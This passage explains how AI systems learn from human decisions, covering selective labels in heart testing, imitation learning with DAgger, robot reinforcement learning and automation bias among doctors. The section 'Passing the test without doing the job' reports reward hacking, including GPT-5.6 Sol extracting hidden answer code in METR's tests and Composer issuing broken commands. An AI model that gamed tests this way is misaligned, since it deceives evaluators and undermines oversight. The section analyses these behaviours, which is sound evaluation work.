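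The data covered 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients to a large, highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterisation in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients received a stent or bypass surgery. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment, using 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived, such as earlier diagnoses, laboratory results and the main symptom. They checked its predictions on patients left out of the training data.

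The records show directly whether doctors tested too many low-risk patients, because every tested patient has a result. In the tenth of tests with the lowest predicted risk, 1% led to treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Testing cost an average of $89,714 per year of life saved, which is below $150,000, a common limit for good value. But 62% of the tests exceeded that limit, and the fifth with the lowest predicted risk cost over $1.3 million per year of life saved.

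The opposite mistake, failing to test patients who should be tested, is harder to establish because untested patients have no results. Even in the highest-risk group, doctors tested only 38.3% of patients. They might have had good reasons not to test the rest, since they could see how a patient looked, hear what she said and read her ECG, and the model received none of this information.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that this objection was partly right. If the model's predictions were correct, testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had left untested would find 2,738 more cases, ten times the 266 that doctors had found. The researchers considered this implausible. When they added stored ECGs to the model, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had one. Doctors were therefore using information that the model lacked, and its predictions for untested patients were too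 high.

So the researchers used the model only to identify groups of patients, and looked at what happened to them. Widely used medical rules recommend considering a test if the risk of a serious heart event in the next 30 days is at least 2%. Among all eligible untested patients, 1.1% had such an event. In the two groups with the highest predicted risk, 8.26% did. If doctors had correctly recognised these patients as safe, few would have had a heart event. The true rate may be higher, because the hospital system recorded non-fatal events only if the patient came back to it.

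Doctors might still have recognised the danger but left a patient untested because they thought the patient was too frail for treatment. But they would normally give even a frail patient an ECG if they suspected a heart problem, so it seems they did not suspect one in the highest-risk untested patients who had no ECG. Of these patients, 4.3% had a serious event, more than twice the 2% threshold.

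Finally, the study compared the hospital's shifts. Some triage teams, the staff who first assess arriving patients, worked on shifts with more testing than others, and patients didn't choose their team. More testing made no clear difference to patients on average. But among those with high predicted risk, the death rate over the next year was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the shifts with the most testing than on those with the least, a reduction of roughly a third. This is evidence that more tests would have helped some high-risk patients, provided the shifts didn't differ in other ways that affected survival. The patients' recorded characteristics were largely similar across shifts.

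How much the hospital under-tested is much less certain than whether it did. Depending on the assumptions, it should have tested between 15.6% and 99.5% more patients than it did, while dropping many of its low-value tests. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also found both kinds of mistake in national insurance records covering 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients. Those records had no ECGs or shift times, so they couldn't repeat their strongest checks.

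The study's results differ from those of the later ECG research, which Obermeyer also co-wrote. In the ECG research, models trained on tested patients ranked the untested ones backwards, whereas in this study the rate of heart events among untested patients rose with predicted risk. The earlier model had far more information about each patient. It also received predictions based on what had happened to other untested patients, so it did not learn from test results alone. Its success therefore doesn't show that developers can safely ignore untested patients.

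Mullainathan and Obermeyer also examined why the doctors made mistakes. The simple model that best predicted whom doctors tested used 49 facts, while the one that best predicted the test results used 224. Doctors weighted the facts they used fairly well, but they ignored many others that, taken together, mattered. They also tested too many patients with chest pain, the best-known symptom of a heart attack. A model that copied their decisions would have learned these habits.

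### Cases on which experts agree

Comparing shifts reveals nothing about patients whom no shift would test. Similarly, if every doctor at the clinic would clear a flat, evenly brown mole, no such mole gets a biopsy, and the developers have no result to give more weight. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, an early version of De-Arteaga's work from 2018, this lack of results is why standard corrections often fail even if the computer has every fact the experts used.

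De-Arteaga and colleagues designed their method of learning from consistent experts partly to fill this gap. If every doctor would clear a certain kind of mole, the developers use "harmless" as a substitute label. For other moles, they use the biopsy results.

Usually only one expert sees each case, so the records don't directly show whether others would have agreed. De-Arteaga and colleagues first train a model to predict the experts' decisions and find the cases where it is nearly certain. They then use *influence functions*, which estimate how much a prediction would change if a particular training example counted for more or less. The method infers that doctors would agree about a mole if the prediction depends on past decisions by many of them, but not if it depends mostly on one doctor who happens to see all such moles. Finally, the developers train a new model on the combined labels.

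On data from the child abuse hotline, this significantly improved the model's precision for high-risk cases that the recorded outcomes missed. Precision is the share of the cases a model flags that it flags correctly. But the researchers identified these high-risk cases partly from the experts' behaviour, so the result isn't independent evidence that the experts were right.

The method fails where experts share an error. If all the clinic's doctors clear every small pink lesion, the method labels all 100 of them harmless, including the 40 melanomas, and there are no biopsy results to contradict those labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the experts' consistent decisions treat demographic groups differently, as a warning sign of bias. That check wouldn't reveal an error that affects all groups equally, but random biopsies would. If the clinic tested 10 of the 100 pink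 lesions at random, the chance of finding no melanoma would be less than 1%.

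## Tasks of many steps: copying actions and learning from success

In many tasks, each action changes the situation in which the next one takes place. A robot that grips a cable badly has to plug it in from that grip, and a coding agent that breaks a program by editing the wrong file has to continue working on the broken program. The skin clinic is different, because a doctor who wrongly clears a lesion doesn't change the next patient's photograph.

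Suppose a robot has learned a task of 100 steps from recordings of a person, and it chooses the wrong action 1% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance of a run without any is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The other 63% of runs contain at least one error, and each error makes further errors more likely. Without this effect, the robot might still do fairly well. The 1% error rate applies to situations like those in the recordings, which come from a person who rarely drops or misplaces anything. After an error, the robot may face a situation that its teacher never reached, so no recording shows how to recover. Another error can then take the robot even further from its training data. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

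### How fast the errors can grow

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how much worse than its teacher a copy can do:

extra cost ≤ T² × ε

Here T is the number of steps, ε is the copy's error rate in situations that the teacher reached, and the loss at each step is at most 1.

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, about one run in ten contains an error. In the worst case, every step after the first error goes wrong too. An early error then spoils nearly 100 steps and an error at the end spoils only one, for an average of about 50. The average over all runs is therefore about 5 spoiled steps, within the limit of 100² × 0.001 = 10. If errors didn't spread, the average would be 0.1. A task twice as long has twice as many chances for a first error, and each error can spoil twice as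 many steps, so the average number of spoiled steps is roughly four times as high.

Ross and colleagues cite an example in which errors do grow this fast. We can picture it as a chain of yes-or-no answers, each depending on the one before. After one mistake, every answer is wrong until a second mistake reverses them back. With an error rate of 1%, a chain of 100 answers contains about 29 wrong ones on average. A developer who tested the model by giving it the correct previous answer each time would expect to find only one.

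Not every task is this unforgiving. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses imitation with the log loss used earlier for the clinic's model, and assumes a teacher who always takes the same action in the same situation. With high probability, a standard measure of the difference between the copy's runs and the teacher's is then at most:

2 × log(M/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded runs, M is the number of candidate models that training chooses from, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. The number of steps doesn't appear in the limit, although a longer task may need more candidate models.

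Results like this apply to tasks made up of separate choices, such as moves in a board game. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), they don't carry over well to continuous control, such as moving a robot's arm. Errors there can grow exponentially, and developers can't rule this out just by finding a better way to train on the same recordings. They have to change the recordings or the way the robot acts.

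### Labelling the situations that the learner reaches

Ross and colleagues changed the recordings. Their method, called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), gets the teacher's answers for situations that the learner itself reaches:

1. The teacher does the task, and the developers train a first model on her recorded actions.
2. The model does the task, and the software records every situation it gets into.
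3. The teacher gives the action she would have taken in each of those situations.
4. The developers add these examples to all the earlier ones and retrain the model.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the version that does best in testing.

In early rounds, the teacher can also control some of the steps so that a poor first model doesn't spend all its time in situations a better one would never reach.

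If there are enough rounds, the limit becomes:

extra cost ≤ u × T × ε + a constant

The error rate ε is now measured on situations that the successive models reached. It may be higher than before, because the model has more kinds of situation to learn. The new quantity, u, is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If she can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But if the robot has dropped a glass, even a perfect teacher can't recover, and u can be as large as T, which makes DAgger's limit no better than the one for plain imitation.

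Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game where karts can fall off a track floating in space. A human expert demonstrated the steering, and each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Plain imitation didn't improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds, and never after 15.

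A similar problem arose in Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A model that copied it would walk up to an obstacle and get stuck, since it had no example of what to do there. DAgger supplied those examples. The gain was smaller for reading handwritten words one letter at a time, where the share of correct letters rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. A wrong letter changes only a small part of the information the model uses to read the next one.

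### Corrections during the work

Labelling every situation is tedious, and people can find it awkward to say how they would steer a kart they aren't driving. Instead, a person can watch the system work, take over when it goes wrong, and then hand back control. Robotics researchers call this *human-gated DAgger*. The software records the person's actions from the moment they take over, so the training data include recoveries from the system's mistakes.

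Users of a learning apprentice make such a correction when they override it in the middle of a task. For example, a programmer might stop a coding agent that has edited the wrong file, undo the change and open the right file. She thereby shows the agent how to recover from a mistake that she might never have made herself. Recordings of staff working without an assistant, like those Meta collected, contain few such examples.

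Corrections also have limits. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, explains in *π*0.6* (2025) that the quality of corrections depends on whether the person steps in at the right time and then acts well. The person will notice a dropped cup but may let a slow or slightly clumsy movement pass. Developers who treat every uncorrected step as correct will then train on those movements, much as they might mistake a user's silence for approval.

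### Learning from wins and losses

A system can avoid some of these limits by trying actions, including ones no teacher took, and learning which lead to success. This is reinforcement learning, which Cursor uses with programmers' reactions as the reward. The reward can also be the result of the task itself, such as whether the plug is in the socket. This result is a kind of outcome label, like a biopsy result, but it applies to a whole series of actions.

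The best-known early success was in the board game Go, where DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in 2016. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone, starting with only the rules, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a network on human games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network but played worse, so a test of agreement with people would have ranked the weaker player higher.

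Go suits this approach because the rules determine who won and a lost game wastes only computing time. The skin clinic can't let its assistant declare lesions harmless at random to find out which patients become ill. Robots fall in between, since failed attempts take time and sometimes damage equipment.

### The same human help, used in two ways

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared imitation with learning from success on real robot arms. Its system, HIL-SERL, starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task. The robot then practises while a person watches and takes over with a hand-held controller when necessary. A separate model processes the camera images and gives a reward only when the task is complete.

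The learning algorithm estimates how much reward each action will eventually lead to. It multiplies each reward by a factor γ for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. For example, if γ is 0.98, success after 50 steps is worth 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, and success after 100 steps is worth about 0.13. The robot therefore learns to work faster without a separate reward for speed.

For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained the same robots with human-gated DAgger. On ten tasks, they used the same number of practice runs and tried to give a similar amount of correction. Imitation treats a person's correction as the right answer. HIL-SERL treats it as one more attempt, whose value depends on what happens next. These are some of the results, with 100 trials for each task:

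| Task | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL | Time with imitation | Time with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Pushing a cable into a clip | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard part | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Passing an object between two arms | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
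| Average of all ten tasks | 54% | 100% | 10.2 s | 5.6 s |

Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt task took 6 hours. Luo and colleagues give a lower average for imitation, 49.7%, because they include two more tasks, flipping an object in a pan and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Live corrections were impractical for those two tasks, so the imitating robots learned them only from demonstrations.

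This is strong evidence that the success signal made a difference, since both methods received similar human help. A robot that succeeds in all of 100 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%, so the results don't show that the robots never fail. Luo and colleagues also ran both methods themselves, and each robot learned a single task in a limited workspace.

The robot still needed human help. When Luo and colleagues repeated three of the tasks without demonstrations or corrections, it never succeeded. A robot that tries random movements will hardly ever insert a memory card, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot flipped the object every time, inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never completed the dashboard task. More demonstrations didn't improve imitation in the flipping task either. The robot trained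 by imitation succeeded 47% of the time after 20 demonstrations and 46% after 200.

### Demonstrations, corrections and practice

Physical Intelligence combined all three sources in a larger model that folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles cardboard boxes (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π*0.6*). The company first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations by many kinds of robot, then on demonstrations of each task. Next, the robot practised, sometimes with a person ready to take over, and people judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

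A long task makes it hard to tell which action caused a failure. If the robot picks up the coffee holder at a bad angle, it may fail only later, when it tries to lock the holder into the espresso machine. Amin and colleagues therefore trained a second model, called a value function, to estimate how many steps remain until success. They then scored an action by how much it helped:

advantage = steps left before − steps left after − steps taken

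Suppose that before the robot picks up the holder, the estimate is 100 steps remaining. If the robot takes 10 steps to grip the holder well and the new estimate is 80, the advantage is 100 − 80 − 10 = 10. If it takes 10 steps to grip the holder badly and the new estimate is 150, the advantage is 100 − 150 − 10 = −60. The bad grip gets a low score even though the failure hasn't happened yet.

The developers kept both good and bad actions in the training data and labeled each one with a positive or negative advantage. When the robot was working, they told the model to produce actions with a positive advantage. They always labeled human corrections as positive, which assumes that the person corrected the robot well.

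Practice and corrections more than doubled how often per hour the robot successfully made espresso and completed a varied laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. To succeed, the robot had to make a double espresso within 200 seconds, or fold, label and stack a box within 600 seconds. In one demonstration, it made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

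This comparison is less well controlled than the one by Luo and colleagues, because the final model had more data than the version trained only on demonstrations. A smaller experiment tested practice without human corrections. The robot folded T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts, and its successful completions per hour rose by 50%. People still had to reset the scene and judge whether each attempt had succeeded, but judging a folded shirt is much easier than folding one by remote control.

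The chess models trained on weaker players did better than any of those players by avoiding their scattered mistakes. Amin and colleagues' claim that imitation can at best match its demonstrations is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is more plausible for speed, because if every operator moves the robot's arm slowly, the most common action is also slow.

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) compares a robot's speed with that of the people who taught it. The robot learned the hardest part of plugging in an Ethernet cable from 15 minutes of practice data, collected over two hours. Its median attempt took 66 time steps, compared with 146 for people operating the robot remotely and 228 for the model before practice. Half of its attempts were faster than every human demonstration in the data set, although a person would probably plug in the cable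 faster by hand than through a robot. The figures are the company's own and cover one short stage of a task.

### Software tests as a measure of success

Programmers can already check results easily with software tests, which run part of a program to check whether it does what it should. For example, a test can check whether a function that sorts names puts them in the right order. A coding agent can attempt a problem thousands of times, and the tests can check each attempt without a person.

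Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, used DAgger to train small language models to fix faults in real software. The teacher was a larger language model instead of a person. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acted, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. Whichever model acted, the label was the action the teacher would have taken.

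On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, students trained with DAgger solved 27.3% with 4 billion parameters and 29.8% with 8 billion. The best alternative method, in which the student always acted and the teacher scored its words, reached about 23% and 26%. DAgger also beat reinforcement learning from test results, whereas Luo and colleagues found the opposite with robots.

One reason may be that DAgger gets more feedback from each attempt. If an agent takes 50 turns, the teacher supplies 50 labels, while the tests used for reinforcement learning supply a single pass or fail. The reinforcement learning method also compared several attempts at the same problem, so it learned nothing when all of them failed. Its developers therefore used only 293 problems, of moderate difficulty, while DAgger used 2,338, which makes the comparison uneven. The students also had a teacher much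 better than themselves, which isn't possible for a model that is already better than any available teacher.

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee good work. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) trained coding agents on corrected runs and found that filtering out only the runs that failed the tests was not enough. For instance, an agent may pass after many pointless steps, and a model that trains on the whole run will learn those steps too.

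### Passing the test without doing the job

A more serious problem arises when a system meets the measure of success in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that sorts any list of names, but the test checks only three lists. The agent could write a function that stores the three correct answers and returns the one that matches the input. This function would pass the test but be useless for any other list. If developers reward the agent for passing, training will make this trick more likely. Cursor's Composer similarly exploited gaps in its reward by learning to issue broken commands on difficult tasks.

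In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that such behaviour can make a model's abilities hard to measure, based on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task didn't allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected such cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

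The result depended on how METR scored those attempts. When it counted them as failures, as it usually does, the estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes raised the estimate to over 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the longest tasks then had no data. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

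Even the strictest scoring leaves the model's real ability uncertain. It may overstate that ability, because METR can mark down only the cheating it detects, or understate it, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR tested a finished model and didn't establish what in its training led to the cheating. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

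Developers can penalise cheating, but the system may then learn to avoid detection instead. If a detector catches 90% of cheating attempts, the other 10% still earn the full reward, and training will favour whatever they have in common. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to penalise the model's chain of thought, the working notes it produces before an answer, because such penalties could teach it to hide its intentions. For the same reason, METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour.

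## When people rely on the system that learns from them

Once the skin clinic installs its assistant, the software stores *assisted decisions*, which doctors make after seeing the system's suggestion. If a doctor accepts the suggestion "clear" without looking closely at the lesion, her record looks the same as that of a colleague who studied it and reached the same conclusion. The next version of the model trains on both as human labels, although the first doctor's label only repeats the previous version's output.

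### How a mistake survives retraining

Suppose that after a faulty update, the assistant suggests "clear" for a kind of melanoma that most doctors would flag. The doctors follow a share f of these suggestions without checking them. They judge the remaining lesions for themselves and are right with probability a. The share of correct labels in the new records is then:

correct labels = (1 − f) × a

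If the next version learns the most common recorded decision, it will repeat the mistake when fewer than half of these labels are correct, which happens when:

f > 1 − 1/(2a)

If doctors who judge for themselves are always right, a is 1, and the mistake survives once the doctors follow more than 50% of the suggestions unchecked. If they are right 80% of the time, the threshold falls to 37.5%, because their own errors add to the ones they take from the assistant. With 80% accuracy, the records for 100 such melanomas would look like this:

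| Suggestions followed unchecked | Recorded as "flag" | Recorded as "clear" | Next version suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | Flag |
| 30% | 56 | 44 | Flag |
| 60% | 32 | 68 | Clear |

At 60%, the next version suggests "clear" again and the doctors follow it as often as before, so the error persists. At 30%, the next version suggests "flag". Doctors who follow that suggestion unchecked are right, so the number of correct labels rises to 86 in the following round. The loop can therefore entrench a right answer as well as a wrong one. But if the doctors come to trust the assistant more over the years, mistakes that would once have disappeared after one update will start to persist.

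Older records can delay this. Suppose the clinic still has records of 100 unassisted decisions about such melanomas, 80 of them correct, and its doctors now accept 60% of suggestions without checking them. After 100 assisted decisions, 112 of the 200 labels are correct, and the model still learns to flag these melanomas. After 200 assisted decisions, 144 of the 300 labels are correct, and the model learns to clear them.

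Pooling the decisions of many doctors doesn't solve the problem either. If they all follow the same wrong suggestion, they all make the same error, and their agreement with the assistant rises. Without a suggestion, the doctors would have judged 20 of the 100 melanomas "clear", but they judge 68 "clear" if they defer to the assistant 60% of the time.

### How often people follow wrong suggestions

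Psychologists call the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions *automation bias*. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first 10 ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 ratings wrong.

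| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The clinic's formula gives a rough estimate of f, the share of suggestions the radiologists followed. Expected accuracy is f + (1 − f) × a when a suggestion is right and (1 − f) × a when it is wrong. The difference is f, or about 60% for the inexperienced radiologists, 57% for the middle group and 37% for the very experienced. This assumes that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others. The experiment can't confirm that because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare these results with readings made without AI.

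A smaller experiment from 2026 did make that comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how 10 readers assessed mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. On mammograms where the tool had failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also looked at these mammograms slightly less intensively. The readers were experienced, with a median of 14 years, according to *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same experiment.

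These figures fall on either side of the clinic's threshold, so the most common decision about these cancers would be correct in training data from unaided readings but wrong in data from assisted readings. The medians cover only 14 cancers, which researchers selected because the tool missed them, so they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary screening.

The readers sometimes overruled the tool. When it marked a healthy area as suspicious, they correctly cleared 39% of the cases, up from 21% unaided. Missing marks therefore seem to have misled them more than false ones. This pattern is worse for a learning apprentice than the reverse, because a melanoma that both the doctor and the assistant overlook doesn't get a biopsy that could reveal the mistake.

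People follow poor advice about writing too. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) asked university students to write a short proposal for a data analysis, then gave each student eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were deliberately flawed. One recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion adopted 65% of the flawed ones. Students who also had to justify each decision in writing adopted 41%, and they accepted the sound suggestions about as often as the others did (86% and 81%).

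An assistant trained on the first group's choices would learn that people mostly welcomed its flawed suggestions, while one trained on the second group's choices would learn to make fewer of them. But writing justifications takes time, and many of them were superficial. A doctor who had to write one for every mole might soon type the same sentence every time.

A suggestion can also influence people who don't accept it. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied people who wrote about social media with an assistant that the researchers had instructed to take one side. They interviewed 19 writers and analysed records of 1,291 writing sessions. Topics the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the finished texts, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Suggestions often appeared before the writers had worked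 out their own ideas, and the writers then developed the suggested idea instead. They still felt in full control, because they could edit anything. If developers trained the next version on these texts, even sentences the writers typed themselves would pass on some of the assistant's opinions.

People can also rely too little on an assistant. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez notes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes mostly from smaller or non-randomised studies, while several randomised trials show that AI helps people detect disease in images. Automation bias is therefore no reason to remove a good assistant, but it does mean that the assistant's effect on a patient is a separate question from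 the quality of the label recorded with its help.

### When unaided skill declines

The threshold also depends on how well people judge without help. If the clinic's doctors get less practice and their unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, mistakes persist once the doctors follow about 29% of suggestions unchecked, instead of 37.5%.

The best-known evidence of such a decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks polyps on the screen, and a randomised trial determined which days it was used. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI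 in the three months after.

Before the doctors began to use AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The two groups of patients differed somewhat in age and sex, but after adjusting for such differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second group.

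This observational study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the decline. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused it. The doctors may have been more tired or hurried after the tool arrived, when they performed 1,382 of the study's examinations, including those with AI, compared with 795 before. The number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, also hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after.

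Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title, suggest instead that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as inspecting the folds of the bowel that are hard to see. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool fails. In a reply to this and other letters, three of the study's researchers describe their work as "hypothesis-generating". They add that if using AI on some days makes doctors worse on days without it, randomised trials will exaggerate its benefits, because the unassisted group will do worse than it would have before AI arrived.

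A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
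|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Their higher detection rate afterwards doesn't show that they had learned from it, because they saw older patients in that period, who have more polyps. After adjustment, there was no clear difference between the first and last periods. Some of these doctors also performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest gain or loss. They would normally have improved with practice over the year and a half or so between the first and last periods, which further complicates the comparison.

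Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested the doctors after removing the tool, while Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who still used it on other days. A decline might appear during use and then fade. The Polish figures also include small adenomas, while the Norwegian ones leave out small polyps. The Polish situation is more relevant to a learning apprentice, because its developers need good labels from people who are still using the system.

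### Learning from the assistant

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell thought such systems might help people improve. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but it used past records from only six doctors.

A much larger experiment provides better evidence, though its participants were not professionals. For *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), Noti and Chen recruited 1,096 people online and asked them to estimate the risk that each of 50 defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. Records showed what the defendants had done. One group of participants never received advice. A second made a first estimate for each defendant, then saw an algorithm's estimate and could change their own. A third saw the algorithm's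 estimate only when a second model predicted that it would help.

Participants learned from the algorithm's advice, and they learned more when they received fewer pieces of it. Their learning could be measured from their first estimate for each defendant, which they made before seeing any advice about that defendant. Among people who never received advice, 52.5% of these estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's. The share was 58.0% among those who always saw the algorithm's estimate afterwards, and 62.5% among those who saw it only when it was likely to help.

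But the advised participants' first estimates also became more like the algorithm's. The difference between the two sets of estimates, on a measure where 0 means they have the same distribution, was 0.92 without advice, 0.47 with selective advice and 0.32 when advice always followed. This makes sense, because copying a good adviser is one way to improve. But a doctor who has used the clinic's assistant for a year may also have picked up its errors, and could overlook the same melanomas even when the assistant is off.

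### Recording the first judgment

The most direct way to get a clean label is to have the doctor enter her decision before she sees the suggestion. The software stores that first decision for training, then shows the suggestion and stores her final decision separately. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 first decisions would be right no matter how many suggestions she later followed, so the next version would learn to flag the melanomas.

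Final decisions can lose good information that first judgments contain. Noti and Chen examined data from an earlier experiment in which people made estimates about defendants. People's first estimates were more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases. In 32% of those cases, people made their estimates worse after seeing the algorithm's estimate.

Having radiologists assess a case before they see the AI's recommendation protects the training data better than it protects the patient. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which some of the AI's recommendations were deliberately wrong. Radiologists who saw the recommendation first followed it in 36.1% of the cases where it was wrong. When they had already made their own assessment, they still changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 33.9%. Adding heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that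 influenced the AI, reduced both figures to about 17% or 18%.

The main drawback is the time this method takes. A doctor has to complete a full assessment before she gets any help, so the assistant can't save her work on the easy cases. If she knows that she can change her answer, she may also enter the first one carelessly. The method suits a choice between "flag" and "clear", but a coding assistant would be pointless if the programmer had to write each function before seeing a suggestion.

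### Leaving some cases unassisted

The clinic could instead switch the assistant off for a random share of lesions. The Polish centres turned their tool on and off by date, which shows that a hospital can arrange something like this without asking doctors to decide case by case.

Adding the unassisted decisions to the training set may not be enough. Suppose the doctors see 1,000 of the melanomas that the assistant gets wrong, 100 of them while it is off. The doctors flag 80 of those 100, but only 288 of the other 900, because they follow 60% of the suggestions unchecked. Only 368 of the 1,000 labels are then correct, so the next version will still learn to clear such lesions. The developers would have to give each unassisted decision a weight of about 6, or train on those decisions alone and accept a much smaller data set. Comparing the two groups is still useful, because a flag rate of 80%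 without the assistant and 32% with it is a clear warning that the assistant is changing the doctors' decisions about this kind of lesion.

Switching the assistant off for some cases can harm patients. If it normally raises the doctors' sensitivity from 80% to 90%, switching it off for a tenth of the clinic's 1,000 lesions means missing about one more melanoma. A clinic could reduce this harm by using old photographs with known outcomes. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, either in routine work or in simulations, and separate audits of how well doctors do with and without it. This practice helps preserve skill and provides data. If the Polish result is correct, though, doctors who use AI on most days may already be less accurate on the days without it.

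### Storing the suggestion with the decision

Developers can't separate assisted from unassisted decisions unless the software records which is which. A useful record includes the suggestion, the version of the model that produced it, the time the doctor saw it, and her decision. Storing this costs little and lets developers trace a mistake to the update that introduced it.

With some unassisted cases for comparison, they can also estimate how often doctors follow suggestions without checking them. In the example above, doctors flagged 80% of the melanomas without the assistant and 32% when it suggested "clear". The estimate is therefore 1 − 32/80, or 60%.

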